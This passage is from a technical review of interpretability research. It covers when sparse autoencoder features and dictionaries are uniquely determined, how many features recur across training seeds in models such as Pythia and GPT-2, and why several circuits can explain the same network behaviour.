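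They use this condition to prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both reconstruct the activations well enough and the data are sufficiently varied. The proof resembles the argument about planes. Each set of $k$ active features spans a flat patch, and the approximate RIP keeps different patches distinct. Low reconstruction error means each patch in the first SAE must lie close to one in the second. If two patches share only the feature for France, they meet along a line that must be nearly the same in both SAEs, and this line identifies the feature.

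Nelson and colleagues found a gap in the first version of the proof while formalising it in the proof checker Lean. They had assumed that each set of active features comes with a varied batch of codes, but the proof needs a batch whose members also share their active features in the second SAE. They now assume that the codes for each set of active features fill a region of positive volume.

In practice, Nelson and colleagues estimate the approximate RIP with an average that can miss a serious failure. They take the $2k$ features that respond most strongly to an activation and average $(\lambda-1)^2$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $A_S^\top A_S$, where $A_S$ contains those features' directions. The eigenvalues all equal 1 if the directions are perpendicular. If two of 80 directions are identical and the rest are perpendicular to them and to each other, the eigenvalues are 2, 0 and seventy-eight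 1s. The average is then only 2/80 = 0.025, although $\delta=1$ and the two features are impossible to tell apart. They report averages of 0.11 to 0.18 on Pythia-160M, which are too high to rule out such duplicates.

### An unknown number of features

The results so far compare dictionaries of the same size, but *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows the sizes to differ. A larger dictionary might, for example, split a feature for dogs into one for poodles and one for terriers. Chen and colleagues count this as agreement if some positive combination of the poodle and terrier features points in nearly the same direction as the dog feature. They prove that, under certain conditions, the smallest valid dictionary is unique up to order, scale and small errors, and every other valid dictionary only splits its features.

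One condition is that the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. Another is that different features seldom occur together. When one feature is active on a token, the probability that any particular other feature is also active must be well below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features. With 16,384 features, the threshold is about 0.8%. Language almost certainly violates this condition, because a feature for Paris would often be active alongside one for France. In simulations with 256 features, the share of features that Chen and colleagues' SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the 6.25% threshold.

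### When the data allow several answers

Some of these assumptions matter for uniqueness itself, and if they fail, different dictionaries can be tied.

**Imperfect reconstruction** removes the guarantee of uniqueness, but it doesn't prove that different dictionaries fit equally well. For activations of length 1 and 40 active features, Nelson and colleagues' theorem requires an error below about 0.7% of the activation's length, even with the most favourable values of its other constants. Their lowest mean squared error on Pythia-160M was 0.148, or about 38% of the activation's length. The requirement is probably much stricter than necessary, because in one of their tests on artificial data, different runs produced almost identical dictionaries with an error of about 3%, which is also too large for the theorem.

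**Features that always occur together** make the dictionary non-unique. If their strengths vary independently, their activations fill a plane, and any two linearly independent directions in that plane reconstruct them with two active features. Nelson and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, for each feature, the data contain two sets of active features that share only that feature. If the strengths are always equal, a sparsity penalty can select a single answer, but it merges the features. Two perpendicular directions of length 1, each active with strength 1, give a penalty of 2, whereas one direction halfway between them gives a penalty of 1.41. Text in which only one of the features occurs could separate them.

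**Concepts that fill a plane or a circle** may have no special axes to find. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts in language models span several dimensions or vary along curves. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, $(\cos t,\sin t)$. One SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their opposites, so that it can represent every point with nonnegative strengths. Another has the same four directions rotated by 30°. The first represents the point (0.6, 0.8) with strengths 0.6 and 0.8, and the second represents it with strengths 0.92 and 0.39. The second has a slightly lower sparsity penalty for this point, but if all times are equally common, the average penalty is

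$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\big(|\cos t|+|\sin t|\big)\,dt=\frac4\pi\approx1.27$$

for both, and for every other rotation. Neither reconstruction nor sparsity can determine the axes.

A larger dictionary could cover the circle with more directions, but rotating them all together would still make no difference, so only the plane is identifiable. Similarity scores can show good agreement even though the choice of axes is arbitrary. After a random rotation, the four directions would still have an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to their closest counterparts.

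A dictionary of the wrong size can also allow several equally good solutions. Spare entries may duplicate a feature or split it in different ways, like excess components in a mixture model. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 entries on data made from 80 features. The average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 between runs. The first score covers only the best 80 matches and the second covers all 160 entries, so they are not directly comparable, but many of the extra entries were near-duplicates.

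If the dictionary is too small, it has to omit or merge features. When Song and colleagues used 80 entries for 800 equally common features in 20 dimensions, the similarity was 0.74 to the true features and 0.62 between runs. Even 0.74 is weak evidence of recovery, because random directions would score about 0.67 against so many features in so few dimensions. When features are equally common, there is also little reason to prefer one selection of 80 over another. Unequal frequencies can favor some selections over others. In another test, a group of features twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many entries.

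**The wrong sparsity level** has similar effects. If two features are never active together, their activations lie on two lines, which an SAE with $k=1$ can identify. With $k=2$, any two independent directions in the same plane reconstruct the activations perfectly. If $k$ is too low, exact reconstruction becomes impossible and the uniqueness theorems no longer apply.

Song and colleagues tested different values of $k$ on data with 8 of 40 features active. Recovery was best at $k=8$ and fell faster below this value than above it. But the activations had only 8 coordinates, so any 8 independent directions could reconstruct all of them. The spark condition would require at least 16 coordinates. So uniqueness in the theorem's sense can't explain the peak at $k=8$, which probably results from how the encoder chooses features or how training proceeds.

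### When only the search fails

Even if there is a unique best dictionary with unique codes, an SAE may not find them.

**The encoder may be too simple.** A standard TopK encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, adds a bias and keeps the $k$ largest results. It can return the right code for every combination of $k\ge2$ features only if $WA$ is the $d\times d$ identity matrix. This is impossible when there are more features than coordinates ($d>m$), because the rank of $WA$ is at most $m$. Song and colleagues prove that a dictionary satisfies the spark condition if encoding $Af$ always returns $f$, since two codes that produce the same activation would then have to be equal. They propose this as a test, but a standard encoder can pass it only approximately when $d>m$.

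Methods that search for the best sparse code separately for each activation can use fewer coordinates than a single linear map. If the dictionary is known and satisfies a suitable restricted isometry property (RIP), they need a number roughly proportional to $k\log(d/k)$, according to Shi and colleagues, whereas the linear map needs nearly $k^2$.

Nelson and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training SAEs that allow negative strengths on artificial activations made from 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.94 across runs, but the overlap between the sets of active features (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) was only 49%. They then kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with *orthogonal matching pursuit*, which adds one feature at a time and readjusts all the strengths after each addition.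 The overlap rose to 91%, so the dictionaries were enough to determine most of the codes, and the original encoders had failed to find them. Training with an encoder that refines its answer in five steps raised the overlap to 99.7% and the similarity of the dictionaries to 0.999. On language-model activations, the same encoder reduced the error but did not make the runs agree more.

**Training is not a convex problem** because it optimises the dictionary and the codes together. Different seeds can therefore end in different local minima, even if only one of them is the lowest. Finding the best feature strengths for a fixed dictionary and a fixed set of active features is convex, as is finding the best dictionary for fixed codes, so neither problem has inferior local minima on its own.

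Chen and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that a simplified training method finds every feature with high probability. The true directions must be random, and the SAE's neurons must learn independently of one another. Their formula requires about 256 million neurons for 256 features, when 3 equally strong features are active at a time and each neuron is active on 1% of inputs. In their simulations, a closely related method worked with 2,048 neurons. They attribute the gap to interaction between neurons, since once one neuron has learned a feature, the others are less likely to learn it.

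A better search helps only if the right dictionary is the optimum of the training objective. In Song and colleagues' test with 16 features, an SAE with the usual sparsity penalty reached a similarity of 0.72 to the true directions, then fell to 0.63 as training continued, where random directions would score about 0.6. One explanation is that the penalty favours a different dictionary from the one that generated the data, in which case more training would keep moving the SAE away from the true features.

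## How many sparse autoencoder features return with a new seed

The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries require more data and better reconstruction than real SAEs have, so researchers train SAEs from different seeds on the same model's activations and count the features that return. Published figures range from less than 2% to more than 90%. Much of this range comes from differences in the SAEs and in how researchers count returning features, but researchers still disagree about which kind of SAE is more stable.

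### Counting shared features

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match two SAEs' features twice, once by encoder vectors, which determine when a feature is active, and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

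By this definition, two of the Pythia SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so a shared feature need not be identical in both runs. But the pairs fell into two fairly distinct groups, close matches and pairs with little in common. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same shared fraction as one-to-one matching.

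With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have no match in any of the eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to return. The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the trend suggested it would level off above zero.

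Agreement between seeds fell when the SAE had more features or could use more of them at once, and rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted whether the feature would be active on other text. Features that returned in more runs scored better on average, but some that appeared in only one SAE also scored highly. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have missed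 the citation feature.

However, a good description of a feature is not evidence that the network uses it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also get high description scores, even though few of their features return with a new seed.

### Average similarity between dictionaries

Song and colleagues proposed a measure without a threshold, the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient* (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $d$ features with decoder vectors $a_i$ and $a'_j$, it is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching $\sigma$:

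$$\text{PW-MCC}=\max_{\sigma}\;\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|\cos(a_i,a'_{\sigma(i)})\big|.$$

PW-MCC equals 1 when two dictionaries differ at most in the order, scale and sign of their features. It was 0.82 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M's residual stream, and 0.79 for SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model.

An average similarity of about 0.80 and a shared fraction of 30% can both be correct, partly because they measure different things. A pair with a cosine of 0.69 adds 0.69 to the average but nothing to the count of shared features. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoders to match, whereas PW-MCC does not include them.

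The choice of measure can't explain the whole gap, though. If only 30% of the pairs in an SAE had a decoder cosine above 0.7, the average could be at most

$$0.3\times1+0.7\times0.7=0.79,$$

and reaching that would require the shared pairs to be identical and all the others to be just below the threshold. In one pair of Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, 83% of the matched features had a cosine above 0.58, and the high average implies that at least half were above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, with averages of 0.72 and 0.33 for the two kinds of pair, would have a lower PW-MCC.

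The SAEs themselves therefore differ in stability. The Pythia SAEs with a PW-MCC of 0.82 had an eighth as many features as the Llama SAEs and used only 20 at a time. Paulo and Belrose's experiments suggest that both differences increase agreement. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each kind of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. The 0.82 therefore shows what researchers can achieve by tuning for consistency, and an SAE tuned for something else may be less stable.

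Matched features with higher cosine similarity seem to have more similar meanings. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate the similarity of matched features' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

Average similarity also hides large differences between common and rare features. The following results are for two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M:

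| Times active per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues explain this pattern with the simulations described earlier, in which runs learned different dictionaries when the SAE had too many entries (the *redundant* regime) or too few (the *compressive* regime). Both can occur in the same SAE, because common features take up more than their share of the entries, leaving too few for rare ones. In a simulation with 400,000 true features and 1,000 entries, the more common features again matched better across runs.

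Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship between how often a feature is active and whether it returns. The most frequently active features returned in all eight other runs and the rarest returned in none, but many unshared features were active more often than typical shared ones. If rare features are usually less stable, filtering by consistency would tend to remove them. Song and colleagues warn that such filtering could lead researchers to overlook features for low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours.

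### Are TopK or ReLU SAEs more stable?

Studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether TopK SAEs or standard ReLU SAEs, which rely on a sparsity penalty, are more stable:

| Study | Language model | Measure | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | PW-MCC | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | PW-MCC | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | Features that return in at least 95% of runs | 50–62% | 76–81% |

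Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, even after allowing for the number of active features. They note that two earlier studies reported that ReLU SAEs on the same model shared more than 90% of their features, and suggest that smaller dictionaries may be part of the reason. That explanation seems unlikely for one of the studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). Its dictionaries had 46,080 entries, with about 26,000 typically in use, while Paulo and Belrose's GPT-2 SAEs had about 27,600.

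Different measures can't explain the conflict. If 76% of a ReLU SAE's features had a match above 0.7, the average similarity across all its features would be at least 0.53, even if the rest had zero similarity. Song and colleagues measured an average of 0.47 on Pythia.

Inactive features are a more likely explanation. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Pythia contained many features that were almost never active, with similarities close to zero. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, so these features lower it considerably. If half the features were inactive and had a similarity of 0.10, while the other half had a similarity of 0.85, the average would be 0.475. The GPT-2 experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* added a training term that revives inactive features. But the studies also used different language models and settings, so testing this explanation would require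 training both kinds of SAE on the same model and comparing only the active features.

TopK also scored higher in Song and colleagues' earlier test on artificial data (0.97 against 0.63). But they gave the TopK SAE the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model.

A fair comparison of stability also has to account for how well each SAE reconstructs the activations. On GPT-2, a ReLU SAE with 62 active features explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with 64, so the ReLU SAE may be more stable partly because it captures less. JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own learned threshold, were more stable than TopK SAEs at similar reconstruction. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features and a TopK SAE with 80 both explained 90% of the variance, but only 3.8% of the JumpReLU SAE's features almost never returned, compared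 with 11.8% of the TopK SAE's.

The training objective also affects how many features return. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs only to preserve the language model's output, not to reconstruct its activations, and found that the resulting features were not robust across seeds. That makes sense because many different activations can lead to the same output, so the SAE has more acceptable solutions.

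### How often each feature returns

Comparing two SAEs shows how many of their features match, but not whether a particular feature returns in half of training runs or in nearly all of them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. All the SAEs saw the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

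The *reappearance probability* of feature $i$ is the share of the other $N=95$ runs that contain a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7:

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\big)\ge0.7\Big\}.$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the feature's decoder vector in the reference SAE, $e_j^{(k)}$ is a decoder vector in run $k$, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The average probability was about 0.75. About 52% of features returned in at least 95% of runs, and the paper calls these *stable*. About 10% returned in at most 5% of runs, and it calls these *unstable*.

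This is much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but their measure is stricter because it also requires the encoders to match. Their SAEs were also larger and trained on different models. One-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched features, so the higher agreement is not due to the use of nearest neighbours.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they responded more often to spelling than to meaning. Among features with good automatic descriptions, "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 classified 100 test features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

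Removing unstable features had little effect. The researchers removed random sets of features from the SAE, rebuilt the activations without them, and put the result back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature. This more than made up for the difference, since four unstable features are active on about 0.72% of tokens in total, against 0.44% for one stable feature. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions.

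These effects are averages over ordinary text. A feature for Supreme Court citations could strongly affect predictions within court documents and still barely change the average. Low average impact is therefore a good reason to ignore unstable features when describing a model's typical behaviour, but not when looking for something rare.

Longer training reduced the number of unstable features, but their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, while the share of stable features was still rising slowly. In GPT-2, stability also increased with depth. In layer 4, 22% of features were unstable, compared with 3% in layer 10.

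### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

A feature may fail to return because the new SAE has no features in that part of activation space, or because it covers the same part with different directions. To distinguish these possibilities, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared the subspaces that unstable features span. For one SAE, it found the $r$-dimensional subspace that best captures the unstable features' decoder vectors. This subspace captured the unstable features of another SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own best subspace did.

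This is less striking than it sounds, because the subspace is large. Measured by *effective rank*, which counts dimensions according to how much the vectors use them, the unstable features fill about 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the same number of stable features fill about 620. A random 500-dimensional subspace would capture, on average, 65% of a vector's squared length, so agreement is informative only if it is clearly above 65% or appears in far fewer dimensions.

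Another test gives better evidence that the unstable features occupy a particular region. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder vectors alone. It worked almost as well on other SAEs' features, which would be surprising if unstable features were scattered differently in each run.

The paper also includes an artificial example in which shared structure leads to unstable features. It had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features for the plane returned only about 25% of the time. The proposed explanation is that SAEs learn different directions within the plane in each run, as in the example of a concept that lies on a circle.

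Rotation within the plane can't be the full explanation, though. If every run placed 20 random directions in the same plane, a given direction would have a 99.7% chance of having a counterpart within 45° in another run, so nearly all of them would count as returning. Most of the SAE's remaining features probably did something else, such as combining the plane with other directions or staying unused.

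The result still suggests that researchers could describe an unstable feature by the subspace around it, which may recur across seeds even if the feature's exact direction does not. But a subspace of several hundred dimensions is far too broad to represent a concept, so they would need to find smaller groups of features whose subspaces also recur.

### Changing the dictionary size

Even perfect agreement between seeds would establish the features only for one dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs of different sizes, including eight on GPT-2 small that range from 768 to 98,304 features, to find out whether a larger SAE adds missing features or just divides existing ones more finely.

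Leask and colleagues' method, *SAE stitching*, inserts a feature from the larger SAE into the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it *novel*. If the reconstruction gets worse, the stitched SAE represents the same information twice, so they swap the feature for the corresponding ones in the smaller SAE instead of adding it. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they classified each feature of the larger SAE by whether it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any feature of the smaller SAE. They went from 768 features to 12,288 by adding the novel features and then swapping the overlapping ones, and the reconstruction improved on average at each step.

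The novel features show that smaller SAEs are incomplete. The overlapping features raise a different problem, because some of them resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once. Suppose the activations represent three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE's solution, even though its "blue square" feature adds no information to "blue" and "square".

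To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, which is an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of an ordinary SAE. The post *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* describes one trained on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 small SAE. It broke down a feature for Einstein, for example, into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. Many of the parts it found resembled the features of smaller SAEs.

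This result undermines the idea that a larger SAE always brings us closer to indivisible features, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 treats Einstein as a combination. A meta-SAE also has an arbitrary dictionary size, and it decomposes the vectors using only their geometry. The network could still have a separate use for the Einstein direction, and we would need to intervene on the network to find out. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of SAE size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

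A larger dictionary doesn't consistently make features more or less stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as they increased the number of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

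### SAEs that start from the same seed

Researchers often compare SAEs that other people have trained, and may not know which random seeds those SAEs started from. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that this probably affected a 2024 study in which Balagansky and colleagues matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers and found good agreement.

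A shared seed may also explain why McCann's SAEs on separately trained Pythia models match unusually well, since features that barely move during training keep their shared starting vectors. It can also make features that do move more likely to match, because two SAEs with the same start may settle on the same solution when several are equally good.

Using different starting weights solves this problem but doesn't make two runs completely independent. The SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's experiments and in the 96-run study were trained on the same data in the same order. Runs with different data might share fewer features, so the published figures could overstate how many features another team would find.

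### Ways to make features more stable

Researchers have tried to improve stability by restricting the dictionary, changing the training objective or combining several SAEs. *Archetypal SAEs*, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, restrict the dictionary. As Nelson and colleagues explain, each feature direction must lie in the convex hull of the data, which makes it a weighted average of real activations. The restriction improved stability in vision models, but attempts to apply it to language-model activations in the 96-run study did not achieve competitive reconstruction.

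Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. They used Paulo and Belrose's criterion but counted only live features, defined as those whose encoder and decoder vectors point in at least slightly similar directions. With the penalty, the fraction of these features shared across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

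However, the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features. With 40 features active at a time, the number alive fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose only from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn similar ones, but they did not test this. Their SAEs without the penalty also shared an unusually small fraction of features across seeds, compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on a larger Pythia model.

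Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether adding a feature's direction to the residual stream changed the generated text as the feature's description predicted. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. These rates exclude features without a valid description, which made up 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE and none from the ordinary one. Counting all 115 as failures would lower the penalised SAE's rate to 8.0%, so the improvement depends heavily on excluding them.

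Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three stages. They first allowed negative feature strengths, then added a penalty that encourages the directions of active features to be nearly perpendicular, and finally used the multi-step encoder from their tests on artificial data. These are their results for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active, using the same measure of overlap as in those tests:

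| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the added penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that, of the 40 features active on a token in one run, only about 23 have counterparts that are active in the other. So two runs can represent the same token rather differently even with a dictionary similarity of 0.81. Allowing negative strengths raised the number to about 31, but it also lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.33 in a test that removes misleading associations from a classifier by switching features off. The other two changes reduced agreement from that level, although the last one gave the best reconstruction.

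*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* combined features from several SAEs instead of changing how a single one learns. The researchers pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, this SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on two of four standard benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to remove most unstable features.

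Pooling seems the most promising of these methods because it improves stability with little loss of reconstruction. Its main drawback is that it requires training several SAEs. It also discards features that appear in only a few runs, including any that are rare but real. Some of the selected features became less reproducible during further training, which suggests that directions that are unlikely to reappear can still help with reconstruction.

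Another approach is to train several SAEs side by side and reward them for learning similar features, as Marks and colleagues did in 2024. This may produce better features, but the SAEs' agreement is no longer independent evidence for those features, because they were trained to agree.

### A useful decomposition or an imperfect estimate

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features a network uses. On this view, there may be many good ways to divide the space, and we should not expect two SAEs to learn the same one. The dependence on dictionary size supports this view, because neither the separate features "blue" and "square" nor the combined feature "blue square" has to be the correct unit.

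Song and colleagues argue that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should treat it as a goal. This fits a more optimistic reading, in which the network has real features and current SAEs estimate them imperfectly. The strongest evidence for that reading is that about half the features in the 96-run study returned almost every time, while very few did in the same experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable features therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned. They could still partly reflect the method, since all 96 SAEs had the same objective and dictionary size.

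The unstable features are harder to explain. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the many local optima of the training objective, which would make it a failure of optimisation. Nelson and colleagues also blame optimisation for the poor agreement of their most accurate SAE. However, the work on reproducible subspaces suggests that several sets of directions may describe the same region equally well, in which case better optimisation would not help. Removing unstable features has little effect, which is compatible with both explanations because it means that the training objective differs little between one version of these features and another. Better optimisation could help to distinguish between the explanations. If it made SAEs of different sizes and designs converge on the same features, the case for real underlying features would be much stronger.

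## How many circuits explain the same behaviour in one network

Retraining an SAE on the same network changes many of its features. The problem is more serious for circuits. When researchers listed every candidate circuit in very small networks, they almost always found that more than one passed the usual tests. In language models, it is harder to tell whether the alternatives are real mechanisms or the tests are too easy to pass.

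### Two tests for an explanation

Some researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. They judge it by its *circuit error*, the share of test inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree:

$$\text{error}(S)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf 1\big[S(x)\neq g(x)\big].$$

Here $S(x)$ is the circuit's answer, $g(x)$ is the network's, and $X$ is the set of test inputs.

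Others start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its variables. To test a match, they run the network on one input (the base) but replace the values of one variable's neurons with their values from a run on another input (the source). They make the same swap in the algorithm. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

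Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two neurons,

$$h_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,x_1+x_2-1),$$

and its output is $h_1-2h_2$, where anything above 0.5 counts as 1. The first neuron is active when at least one input is 1 (an OR gate), and the second only when both are (an AND gate). One algorithm for the last step is "OR and not AND". Another is "OR and AND differ". Both give the right answer on all four inputs, because AND is never 1 when OR is 0.

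An interchange intervention can create that missing case. If we run the network on (0, 0) but copy $h_2$ from its run on (1, 1), the output is −2, which counts as 0. The first algorithm predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. But when we swap $h_2$, the algorithms disagree on only this one of the 16 pairs, so the wrong algorithm still has an IIA of 94%. A researcher who tested 20 random pairs would have a 28% chance of missing the difference.

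A third algorithm, which counts the ones and checks whether the count is 1, passes every test. If the two neurons together represent the count, copying both from another input always produces that input's answer, as the algorithm predicts. This algorithm and "OR and not AND" both have an IIA of 1 despite having different intermediate steps, though we could call the third algorithm a coarser description of the same computation.

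### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested its possible circuits one by one and found 85 with zero error. For each circuit, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that the gates' values fitted the activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with at least one for each algorithm. These mappings assign an algorithm's gates to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, and the count leaves out any that a broader assignment already covers.

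There are so many interpretations partly because a neuron can have more than two activation levels. In the example above, $h_1$ can be 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we set it between 1 and 2. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. In half of them the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other half these roles are reversed.

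The totals overstate the number of meaningfully different explanations. A circuit that works with or without some connection counts twice, so five optional connections can turn one circuit into 32. Some of the algorithms are also rewritings of each other, such as "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)". IIA is also fairly selective, since only 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed in that second network. Still, when Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with many networks, no network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect minimal mapping.

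As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training one network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because each task then had less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks, so we can learn little from this result about wide layers.

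### Circuits as estimates

Language models have too many possible circuits to list, so researchers use a sample of prompts to estimate which connections matter. One common method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures how much the resulting circuits vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

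One study resampled the original prompts 100 times, with replacement, and found a circuit from each sample. It compared the circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56, which means two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average of 0.80.

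Some of this variation comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection typically varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When a simpler gradient approximation was used to estimate the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Choosing a fixed set of connections from such noisy scores turns small score differences into different circuits.

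Changing the method's settings had larger effects, with Jaccard indices as low as 0.07 and 0.09 in the instruction-tuned Llama model. These values overstate the disagreement because the circuits were tiny. The 0.07 comes from circuits of 9 and 6 connections that share one. The 0.09 comes from circuits of 10 and 28 connections, which could have scored at most 0.36, even if the larger had contained the smaller. The circuits behind the 0.07 are also poor explanations, because every setting tried on that task produced a circuit that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

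Méloux and colleagues point out that this instability doesn't prove non-identifiability, because more prompts or better approximations might remove much of it.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

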